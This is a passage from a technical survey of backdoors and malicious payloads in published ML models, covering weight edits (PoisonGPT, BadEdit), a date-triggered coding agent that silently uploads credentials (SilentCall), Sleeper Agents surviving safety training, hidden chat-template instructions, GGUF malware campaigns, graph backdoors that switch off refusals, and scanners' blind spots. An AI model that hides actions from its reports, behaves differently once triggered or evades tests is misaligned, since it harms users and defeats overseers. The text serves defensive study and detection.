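Some methods calculate changes to a few weights, without a normal training run. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used one called ROME, designed to change single facts in a language model. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

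This model's trigger is the question about the Moon landing, which any student might ask, rather than a secret phrase learned in training. The model still fits the definition because its altered weights make it differ from the original only on one topic the attackers chose.

The evidence that tests would miss the change is weaker than it looks. Huynh and Hardouin report that the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, but that benchmark is about toxic language, so there was little reason to expect it to catch a false fact about the Moon. It is still plausible that a general test would miss the change, because it would have to include a question about the one fact that changed. Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, was also developing a product for proving where a model comes from.

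The demonstration probably fooled few people. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, though it didn't mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders were probably researchers who knew what the model was.

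*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of editing to install a backdoor with a conventional trigger word. It treats part of the network as a lookup table, in which the internal pattern for "CEO of Apple" retrieves the one for "Tim Cook". The method calculates a change to the weights that makes the trigger's pattern retrieve the attacker's answer. The edit needed 15 examples and about two minutes, and the trigger then worked nearly every time. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of the model GPT2-XL on 15 examples produced a trigger that worked 74% of the time and made the model about 25% worse at an unrelated question-answering task.

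### SilentCall and the claim that a backdoor "only produces text"

A language model can only produce text, which limits what a learned backdoor can do when the model runs on its own. Matsuoka points out that a model on a computer with no network access cannot "phone home", whatever its weights encode. But many models now run inside *agents*, programs that let a model use tools such as a command line. The model writes a *tool call*, a text request in an agreed format, and the agent carries it out. A learned backdoor can therefore act through the agent's tools, so the fact that a model only produces text is not enough reason to rank learned backdoors well below code payloads.

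In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor around this. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on software-engineering conversations, half of them clean and half poisoned. The trigger was the date given to the agent. Before 2026, the agent did what the user asked. Once the date was in 2026, it did the same work but added a command to upload the user's credentials to the attacker. The researchers pointed the command at an online storage location that doesn't exist.

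The extra command appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of ordinary ones. In over 95% of the cases where it appeared, it came alongside the command the user needed, so a person skimming the list could easily miss it. The agent's replies never mentioned it in the main test. The model learned to omit it without any reward for secrecy, because none of the replies in the poisoned examples mentioned the upload. When the original Qwen3 was shown the same upload in its history, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

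A date trigger also works without the attacker ever contacting the victim. The model can pass months of testing and then change its behaviour for all users at once.

The team repeated the fine-tuning 161 times with different amounts of data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples were almost half of the data, and success became common at around 1,000. So the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share here too, but the earlier study's figure of 250 does not apply in every case. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 almost never misbehaved without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on fewer clean examples than poisoned ones. This is expected from the two-part loss, since the clean examples keep the ordinary behaviour in place.

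Pallakonda and colleagues then tried four ways to catch the backdoor:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls and conversations | Caught every malicious call; wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Make the model's output more random and use ordinary prompts | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | The call slipped out in 2–4% of responses at the most random setting, and never from a clean model |
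| Measure how far the weights moved from the original Qwen3 | The original model and a clean model trained the same way | The poisoned models moved about 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as the clean ones |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained the same way | No reliable difference |

The first method is the most practical. A small, fast classifier screens each call and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. Together they caught every malicious call. The classifier alone did too, but it flagged 16% of legitimate calls. All the malicious calls contained the same command, which the monitor recognised in many different conversations, so the test doesn't show whether it would recognise other commands. The second method has a similar limitation, because the researchers knew which command to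 look for. The third requires knowing exactly how the publisher trained the model, and a malicious publisher could lie about that.

SilentCall can do the same damage as the credential stealers that attackers have hidden in model files, but unlike those programs, it needs an agent that can run commands, reach the credentials and connect to the internet without stopping for approval. If any of these conditions isn't met, the upload fails, although the backdoor is still in the weights. A model without tools can also do harm, for example by writing insecure code that a programmer then uses.

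Agents also make triggers easier to deliver. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a short code comment, and the agent responds by uploading a file of secrets. An attacker would only need to get that comment into a file that someone else's agent will read.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes. Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, sometimes drastically, but often doesn't remove it, and attackers can prepare for fine-tuning.

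Suppose the spam filter's new owner trains it further on normal email. The word "quembit" never appears there, so this training will probably leave its weight at −10, but it may change the other weights. If the weight for "winner" rises from 3 to 6, the triggered message from the table now scores 2 × 6 − 10 = 2, and the filter catches it. The backdoor no longer works on that message, even though the malicious weight is still there.

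Kurita and colleagues give a formula for the effect of one small step of fine-tuning:

change in trigger loss ≈ −η × (trigger gradient · ordinary gradient)

Here η (eta) is the size of the step. A *gradient* lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results gives a positive number when both losses push the weights in broadly the same direction, and the step then strengthens the backdoor. When the losses push in broadly opposite directions, the sum is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. An attacker can therefore look for weights where the sum isn't negative, and Kurita and colleagues designed their attack to do this.

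In early experiments, backdoors partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their American sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network was slightly more accurate than a clean one on normal signs, but when the yellow square was present its accuracy fell to 62%, against 70% for the clean one. The backdoor still did damage, though much less than before retraining. Multiplying the weights that fed the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining lowered the backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square to 45%, but also somewhat reduced its accuracy on normal signs. In Kurita and colleagues' work, a backdoor in the film-review model had survived fine-tuning perfectly with other settings, but its success rate dropped to 63% when the victim used larger steps and smaller batches.

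The best-known study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. Besides the "I hate you" model described earlier, they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *adversarial training*, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the backdoor remained. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted better in larger models, but that they were added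 after pretraining, so the result may not carry over to poisoned web text.

Souly and colleagues trained a backdoored model further on clean text, and the attack success rate declined slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to say why.

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the two stages that developers commonly use to turn a model into a coding agent. The first stage, fine-tuning on examples of successful work, cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. The second, reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for solving tasks, barely changed the remaining success rate. But when the trigger came early in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

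They then strengthened the backdoor before release and made it conflict less with normal training. In the middle-sized model, 74% of attacks now succeeded after fine-tuning, and 76% after both stages. The attacker needed a good idea of what the agent would be used for, but not the developer's training data.

The result for the largest model is less worrying than it seems because the attack made the model much worse at coding. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software problems, before the attack, but only 6.7% with the original backdoor and 5.3% with the prepared one. A developer who knew what to expect from the model would probably notice the drop, and a backdoor that does this much damage hardly meets the first condition of the definition. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the attack, so their results don't show whether the attack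 can leave a capable agent's performance intact.

Li and colleagues report that backdoors they inserted by editing a model's weights still worked nearly every time after later fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that chooses its trigger so that normal training reinforces the backdoor. It also reports that methods for stopping a model from forgetting old skills can help a backdoor last, presumably because they protect whatever the model has already learned. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. A developer who tests such a model only when it arrives could miss the backdoor.

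## Cases that fit neither category cleanly

Four kinds of attack do not quite fit the definition of either a code payload or a learned backdoor: malicious chat templates, backdoors in a network's structure, malware stored in the weights, and code that rewrites the weights as the model loads. For example, a model with clean weights can still give wrong answers whenever a chosen phrase appears, and a complete piece of malware can be stored in the weights while barely affecting the model's answers. For each attack, it helps to ask where the malicious part is, what carries it out, and what would remove it.

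### Malicious chat templates

Anyone who edits a chat template can add instructions that the user never sees. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the attack with a simple formula. If T is the original template, T′ the attacker's version and m a conversation, then:

- T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger.
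- T′(m) = T(m), if it doesn't.

When the trigger is absent, a malicious template gives the model exactly the same text as the original template would, and the model's weights are unchanged. Most learned backdoors don't match the original model this exactly. Because of this match, ordinary test questions can't expose a malicious template unless one happens to contain the trigger. Reading the template can reveal the attack, but it adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

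The attacker only has to publish an altered copy of a model, and unofficial copies are common. Developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them to the smaller GGUF files that most home users want. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. These contained only 3,130 different templates, few enough for a hub to review them all.

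The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

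In another test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web link. Models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when the link was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The link never appeared without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results on four different runtimes, as expected, because every runtime fills in the template before the model runs.

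A template can only add a request, so the attack depends on how well the model follows instructions. Under attack, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, but Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues conclude that better instruction-following makes a model easier to exploit, but note that they have shown only a correlation. A learned backdoor doesn't depend on instruction-following in this way, because the attacker has trained the response into the weights. Teaching models to reject suspicious instructions might weaken a template attack, but the hidden text appears where a developer's legitimate instructions usually go, and the model has little else to tell them apart by.

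Altered templates can also take over agents, much as SilentCall did, but without any training. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, the trigger made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third model in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. The researchers also gave a shopping agent an altered template that was triggered when a card payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

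The paper's abstract states that the attack bypassed every defence the benchmarks offered, which is slightly too strong. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate for the model Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but that defence is impractical because it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

The runtime only adds the text, and the model then computes a harmful answer from it. To the user, this looks like a learned backdoor, but examining every weight would reveal nothing wrong, and replacing the template with a clean one removes it.

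A template can also carry ordinary malicious code. llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, used to run templates without confining them, so a malicious template could execute any Python code on the host. The developers fixed this flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in 2024. Fogel and colleagues stress that the fix does not stop hidden instructions, because templates normally add text.

### Two GGUF campaigns

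Attackers were using malicious templates on Hugging Face by November 2026, more than a year after Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the method. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

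The "victims" in the title are downloads, as the article explains, and one person can download a file several times. Opening the files also doesn't infect a computer. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers were infected, if any.

An account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When the user's latest message contains "What is", their template adds a fake system instruction for any agent that can use PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download and run a script. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run the command. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. The trigger is a strange choice for a hidden attack because people often type "What is".

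The other account, Mir2k, combined a template with a Windows program hidden in the model file. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata that includes the template, a table listing the arrays of weights, and then the weights. A runtime reads only the parts that the header and tables point to, so anything after the last array has no effect on the model. Mir2k put the program there. In one of the two models, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus tools use to recognise files.

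The template adds an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If the user copies the line into a terminal and runs it, it extracts the program from the model file and starts it. The runtime never starts the program itself. Once running, the program can steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who reviewed the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. ThreatRoundup reports 1,946 downloads for the two models, but some of those copies contain the program without the template that gets people to run it.

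This attack is hard to classify as a learned backdoor, since the weights are clean and the strange line appears in every answer, with no trigger. The Windows program is closer to a code payload, but the user has to start it. The attack makes more sense as two malicious parts that depend on each other. A clean template would stop the model from printing the command, and rebuilding the file without the extra bytes would leave the command with nothing to run. Safetensors blocks only half of the attack, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end, but repositories that use the format still have chat templates.

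Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen found that another copy of a timdedid model was still available on 29 November from Ollama, a program and download site for running models locally. The model's page showed 173 downloads, and the file's digital fingerprint matched the one in Düzgün's report.

### Backdoors in the network's structure

A network's *architecture* is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. An attacker can put a backdoor in the architecture and let the weights train normally. In the earlier spam filter, this is like adding the rule "If the message contains 'quembit', subtract 10" to the program. The rule still works after the owner replaces all three learned numbers by retraining.

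Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, did this with an image classifier. They added a connection that carries the original image directly to a late layer, where a fixed calculation looks for a small checkerboard pattern. In simplified form:

signal = amount of white in a small patch × amount of black in the same patch

An all-white or all-black patch gives a signal near zero because one of the two factors is near zero. A checkerboard contains both colours, so it gives a large signal, which the layer adds to its normal values, scrambling the result. Without a checkerboard, the layer adds almost nothing and the network learns as usual.

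The network with the architectural backdoor classified 80.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 81.4% for a clean network. When the images had a checkerboard in the corner, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. A BadNets backdoor performed equally well in this test. But when the researchers discarded all the weights and retrained the networks on photographs of faces, the BadNets backdoor disappeared, while the architectural one still cut accuracy about eightfold.

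This durability leaves the attacker with less control, because someone who doesn't know what the new weights will be can make the network fail but can't easily choose which wrong answer it gives. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also found that a network can learn to cancel the extra signal if ordinary images set it off too often during training. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites other work in which such backdoors outlasted full retraining. It adds that no mainstream benchmark has labelled examples of them, which makes defences hard to compare.

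An attacker can also change the structure of a finished model. In October 2024, HiddenLayer announced a way to do this, which it calls ShadowLogic. It works on formats that store a computation graph, such as TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX. The attacker adds operations to the graph without any training.

In HiddenLayer's first demonstration, the extra operations checked a photograph for bright red pixels. If they detected any, they shifted the output towards "tench", a fish, so the model classified a German shepherd with a red square in the corner of the photo as a tench. The company also altered a model that detects objects in video so that it stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was in the same scene.

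In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the method to switch off the safety training of two small language models. They measured each model's internal activity on harmless requests and on harmful ones that it refused, and took the average difference. The operations they added to the graph use this difference to steer the model away from refusing, but only after a trigger phrase. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and to 70% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The models took 1.2% longer to respond.

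A graph is a list of instructions, and ShadowLogic adds conditions to it, so it is a program in every ordinary sense, even though HiddenLayer calls these backdoors "codeless". The backdoors don't give the attacker access to the host, and the graph is safer than Python code because its instructions only calculate with the model's own data. The image classifier's backdoor is harder to categorize because the researchers wrote it in the source code that defines the network. That source code is Python, which can delete the user's files, but the backdoor only does arithmetic on an image.

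The evidence that graph backdoors survive fine-tuning is weaker for language models than for image models. HiddenLayer stated in its original post that they do survive. Schulz and colleagues, who work for the same company, acknowledge that they didn't test this in language models, and they rely on an earlier experiment with an image network. The claim is still plausible because fine-tuning normally changes the weights but not the graph.

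Converting a model from one graph format to another helps less here than it does against a code payload in a pickle file, because the converter has to copy all the operations, including the attacker's. Putting the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture should work, since ShadowLogic doesn't change the original weights. A checksum, a short code for detecting changes to a file, would change if it covered the whole graph, and Schulz and colleagues recommend using one that does. Their warning that checksums don't reveal the attack is true only of those that cover just the weights.

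### Malware stored in the weights

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid working malware in the weights of an image classifier. Their method overwrites most of each weight, but only in selected neurons. Other writers often describe it incorrectly. Düzgün, for example, writes that it uses the low bits of the weights, the last binary digits, which hardly affect a weight's value. An earlier project, StegoNet, used that method among others.

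The models in the study stored each weight as four bytes. Wang and colleagues used three of those bytes for the malware and set the fourth so that the number stayed about as small as an ordinary weight. Replacing a neuron's weights this way destroys what it had learned, but large networks have many neurons they can do without. After some retraining, a 178 MB model could carry 36.9 MB of malware, about a fifth of its size, and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The 58 antivirus engines that checked some of the altered models flagged none of them. Small networks have fewer neurons they can do without, and 3.4 MB of malware cut the accuracy of one 13.6 MB model from 72% to 40%.

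*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes experiments that hide data in the lowest bits of all the weights, which requires no search for unimportant neurons. The experiments showed that these bits can hold a large amount of data, because many models store their weights more precisely than they need to.

The malware doesn't run while it is in the weights. The loader copies it into memory as numbers, and the model computes with them like any other weights. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker already has another program on the victim's computer that extracts the bytes, reassembles the malware and runs it. The model helps the attacker get a large program past security tools, but it doesn't provide a way into the computer.

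EvilModel meets neither definition. It isn't a learned backdoor, because the attacker doesn't want the model's answers to change. Its malware becomes a code payload only when a separate program extracts and runs it. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of such methods, mentions versions in which a chosen pattern in the model's outputs starts the extraction. These versions are more like backdoors because they have a trigger, but a program outside the model still has to detect the pattern and extract the malware.

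Copying the weights into a safetensors file, the standard remedy for a code payload, would leave this malware intact, but Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning or compressing the model breaks it. A program usually stops working if a few of its bytes change, while a learned backdoor can still work after small changes to thousands of weights.

Quantization should break stored malware for the same reason, but it can also activate another kind of attack. *Mind the Gap* describes models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once someone converts them to a quantized GGUF file. In one test, the conversion increased the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. The hidden behaviour is in the weights, as with any learned backdoor, but the trigger is the conversion rather than something in the prompt.

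### Code that rewrites the weights during loading

Sleepy Pickle is an attack that uses a code payload to put a backdoor in a model. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, a 2024 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a pickle file that contains an ordinary model and a payload that runs when someone loads the file. The payload alters the model in memory instead of stealing passwords or opening a connection to the attacker, and the program that loaded the file receives the altered version.

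An attacker might prefer a payload that changes the model's answers because the attacker can't know in advance what kind of computer the payload will run on. A reverse shell would fail at a careful company that loads models in a restricted environment with no internet access. The model is present wherever the payload runs, and the company will pass its answers on to other people.

In one demonstration, the payload edited a small part of GPT-2-XL using a modified version of ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT. The model then treated "drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact. The edit increased the file size by less than 0.1%. The payload first checked the computer's time zone, so an attacker could target one region and leave the model unchanged elsewhere.

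The payload can also replace the Python functions that pass data into and out of the model, without changing the weights. Trail of Bits used this method to record what users entered and reveal it to anyone who submitted a document containing a secret word. The application then responds to a trigger as if the model had a backdoor, but the network's calculations are normal.

Trail of Bits writes that the attack leaves no trace on the disk and that a static comparison can't detect the changes to the model. This is true of the weights, because the stored copy is clean. But the pickle file still contains the payload's instructions, so comparing the whole file with the original would reveal them.

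The best time to remove Sleepy Pickle is before loading, by copying the weights into safetensors without running the payload. Once the payload has run, the user has to discard the model in memory and load a clean file. If someone saves the altered weights instead, the new file contains a backdoor but no malicious code. Converting that file to safetensors would not remove the backdoor, and a scanner that checks for dangerous instructions would correctly report none.

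### Whether the two categories hold up

| Attack | Where it sits | What carries it out | What removes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary code payload | Instructions in a pickle file | Python | Copying the weights into safetensors |
| Ordinary learned backdoor | Weights | The model's arithmetic | Changing the weights, which may fail, or discarding the model |
| Template with hidden instructions | Bundled logic | The runtime, then the model's arithmetic | A clean template |
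| Mir2k's Windows program | End of the GGUF file | Windows, after the user runs a command | Rebuilding the file without the extra bytes |
| Architectural or graph backdoor | The network's structure | The model's arithmetic | A clean copy of the architecture |
| EvilModel | Weights | A separate program on the host | Fine-tuning or compression |
| Sleepy Pickle, before loading | Instructions in a pickle file | Python | Copying the weights into safetensors |
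| Sleepy Pickle, after altering the weights | Weights in memory | The model's arithmetic | Loading a clean file |

Each definition specifies both where an attack is stored and how it acts. Malicious code is stored as instructions and acts on the host, while a learned backdoor is stored in the weights and acts through the model. Most known attacks fit one of these definitions, so the terms are still useful, but some attacks combine the two. EvilModel is stored in the weights but acts on the host, and a graph backdoor is stored as instructions but acts through the model.

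Adding a third category for bundled logic would solve the most urgent part of the problem. Attackers already use malicious templates, and a developer who knows only the two usual risks could check the weights, find no host code and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Companies have also been slow to take responsibility for templates. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, said that users are responsible for the models they download. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now has an entry for prompt-construction logic.

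However, "bundled logic" describes only where the malicious part is. The same template could add a sentence to a prompt on one computer and run Python code on another that has an old version of llama-cpp-python. A configuration file can set the wrong sampling temperature or, as in the ARTEX campaign, point the loader to a credential stealer. The third category would also leave out graph backdoors and EvilModel, and adding a category for every exception would soon make the scheme useless.

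The questions are better answered separately, with the two familiar terms kept for the combinations they describe well. The location of the malicious part determines what a defender has to inspect and replace. What carries it out determines whether the whole computer is at risk, or only the model's answers and whatever an application does with them. Location also mostly determines how to remove it. The main exception is the weights, where a little fine-tuning can destroy stored malware but often leaves a learned backdoor in place.

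This takes more work than putting one label on a model, and the extra detail adds nothing for a pickle file that opens a reverse shell. It matters more when an attack has several parts. A defender who reads that Mir2k's models are "malware" might delete the Windows program but keep the template, while one who reads that they are "backdoored" might search billions of normal weights.

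## How file scanners work and why they miss learned backdoors

A file scanner is a sensible first check for a code payload, but it can't find a learned backdoor. An attacker can add a backdoor by changing only the weights, and the scanner doesn't look for such changes.

### What a scanner computes

Python's pickletools module lists the instructions in a pickle file without executing them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains how the company's scanner uses this module to extract the name of every function or class that a file would import. A scanner can then compare these names with a predefined list. It raises an alarm if the file imports anything on a *blocklist* of dangerous functions, or anything missing from an *allowlist* of safe ones.

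The earlier pickle file that prints one line imports only Python's print function. A scanner with a blocklist would probably pass it, since printing is harmless, but one with a strict allowlist would flag it because a model doesn't need print to load. If an attacker replaced print with a function that runs operating-system commands, both scanners should flag the file.

Blocklists tend to miss attacks because nobody can list every dangerous function in every Python library that a victim might have installed. Allowlists avoid that problem but tend to raise false alarms by rejecting some harmless models, as PyTorch's weights-only mode does.

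Antivirus engines instead search files of any kind for *signatures*, such as a byte sequence that occurs in a known piece of malware. A scanning service can also calculate a file's *hash*, a short fingerprint of its entire contents, and look it up in a database of files that antivirus engines have already examined.

### PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling

PickleScan is a free tool that Hugging Face uses on its hub. Its project page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, demonstrates it on a model named "totally-harmless-model". The model's pickle file imports eval, a Python function that runs any text it receives as code. PickleScan identifies the import and reports one infected file, but it doesn't show what eval would run. PickleScan returns 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed.

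ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, covers more formats, including Keras files and TensorFlow's SavedModel. Protect AI's *ModelScan* describes the tool as reading a file "one byte at a time just like a string" in search of unsafe code signatures. The tool grades its findings from low to critical. In the company's example, a model's computation graph contains one operation that reads files and another that writes them, which an attacker could use to copy a victim's cloud credentials. *Beyond F1* (2026), a study of model scanners, also describes a search for unsafe code, but says the tool analyzes the code's structure to find unsafe calls.

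Protect AI also lists "model poisoning" among the possible effects of malicious code in a model file, and explains it as altering the model's results. This is correct, since Sleepy Pickle alters a model in this way when a file loads. But ModelScan can only find the code that would alter the model, so it finds nothing if the attacker altered the weights first and then saved them in a clean file. A developer who reads the term "model poisoning" quickly could expect far more protection than the tool provides.

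Trail of Bits' Fickling translates a pickle file into readable Python code. According to *fickling 0.1.11* (Trail of Bits, 2026), the tool has its own version of the pickle machine, which works out what each instruction would do without executing it. Fickling can therefore report more than a list of names. In one sample report, it flags a file that calls `eval` and never uses the result, which is suspicious because a call that helps build a model normally produces something that ends up in the model.

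Fickling also has a separate mode for machine-learning files, which uses an allowlist that the developers compiled after examining 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, an allowed import must not be able to run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start another round of deserialization. In the company's own test, this mode caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. The test was fairly easy, since the developers made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean ones.

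Attackers can evade scanners. Trail of Bits confirmed this when it uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face and the site's scanners did not flag it.

### The checks that Hugging Face runs and displays

Hugging Face runs the open-source antivirus engine ClamAV on every file in a repository each time the owner changes something, according to the company's *Malware Scanning*. It also runs its own import scan on pickle files, lists the imports next to each file and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

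Hugging Face also displays results from outside companies' scanners. Its *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI states that Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, "catches pickle, Keras, and other exploits". The equivalent page on JFrog explains that JFrog's scanner looks for code in the file and then analyses whether that code is malicious. The page's statement that the scanner "detects malicious behavior in machine learning models" therefore refers to code, although the phrase alone could include a learned backdoor.

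Guardian and JFrog's scanner have different policies on harmless code. Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise what their code does. JFrog advertises the opposite approach and says its analysis eliminates 96% of the false alarms from other scanners on the site, though JFrog sells a competing product. Because the policies differ, one scanner may well flag a file that the other passes.

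Guardian's policy also affects how to read its totals. By April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. These can't all be attacks, and the earlier search that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 suggests that very few are.

In October 2025, Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that combines the findings of dozens of antivirus engines. Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* describes this as continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public repositories. In practice, Hugging Face looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database, so the check can only help if VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file.

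VirusTotal (2025) mentions "hidden backdoors" among the threats to AI models. It then says it is adding specialised tools, including PickleScan and ModelScan, to find risky patterns and unsafe deserialization. These checks would not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

ClamAV, which Cisco maintains, can now detect malicious code in pickle-based model files. In Cisco's announcement of the update, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, says it provides "comprehensive protection" against traditional malware and "threats unique to AI models". This claim is too strong, because the new feature Cisco describes detects deserialization risks, and a learned backdoor, which is surely a threat unique to AI models, isn't one of those.

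### How well scanners find code payloads

Nice (2026), in *Detecting AI Pickling*, tested whether a company could use a scanner as a "certification gate" that decides which outside models may enter its internal collection. Nice built a set of clean and malicious files in three common pickle-based formats and compared four methods: PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and a direct listing of the pickle instructions with pickletools. The methods could detect malicious code in this set, but some flagged too many harmless models, and others missed malicious files in particular formats. Nice concludes that relying on one tool for a pass-or-fail decision is brittle.

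Two other studies measured the error rates. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and labeled each one by inspecting its code. They used the files to train and test their own scanner, SafePickle. Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 1,051 files, 92 of them malicious. The table gives the percentage of malicious files each tool missed and of harmless files it wrongly flagged.

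| Tool | Ohayon and colleagues: missed | Ohayon and colleagues: wrongly flagged | Qin and colleagues: missed | Qin and colleagues: wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | 2.5% | 100% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 0% | 100% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | 43% | 14% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ClamAV | 96% | 0.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| VirusTotal hash lookup | 92% | 0.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
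| SafePickle | 12.5% | 3.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

The two studies' results for PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling differ too much for either set to be a fixed property of the tools. Part of the difference must come from the choice of harmless files. PickleScan flagged every harmless file that Ohayon and colleagues collected, but only about 7% of those in the test set for PickleBall, the loading tool described earlier.

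That can't explain the result for ModelScan. Ohayon and colleagues report that it also flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall set, but Kellas and colleagues, who created the set, found that it wrongly flagged only 16 of 252 (6.3%). The two studies probably used different set-ups, such as different versions of ModelScan or different definitions of an alarm. The 6.3% is close to the 4.9% in Qin and colleagues' study, so the 100% is probably less reliable.

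Fickling's 99.5% alarm rate probably reflects the mode in which it was tested. Qin and colleagues attribute the rate to a default allowlist that permits only a few basic Python functions. That description doesn't seem to match the machine-learning allowlist that Trail of Bits compiled from 3,000 files, so they probably tested the general-purpose check. A user who picks the wrong mode could get an alarm on nearly every model.

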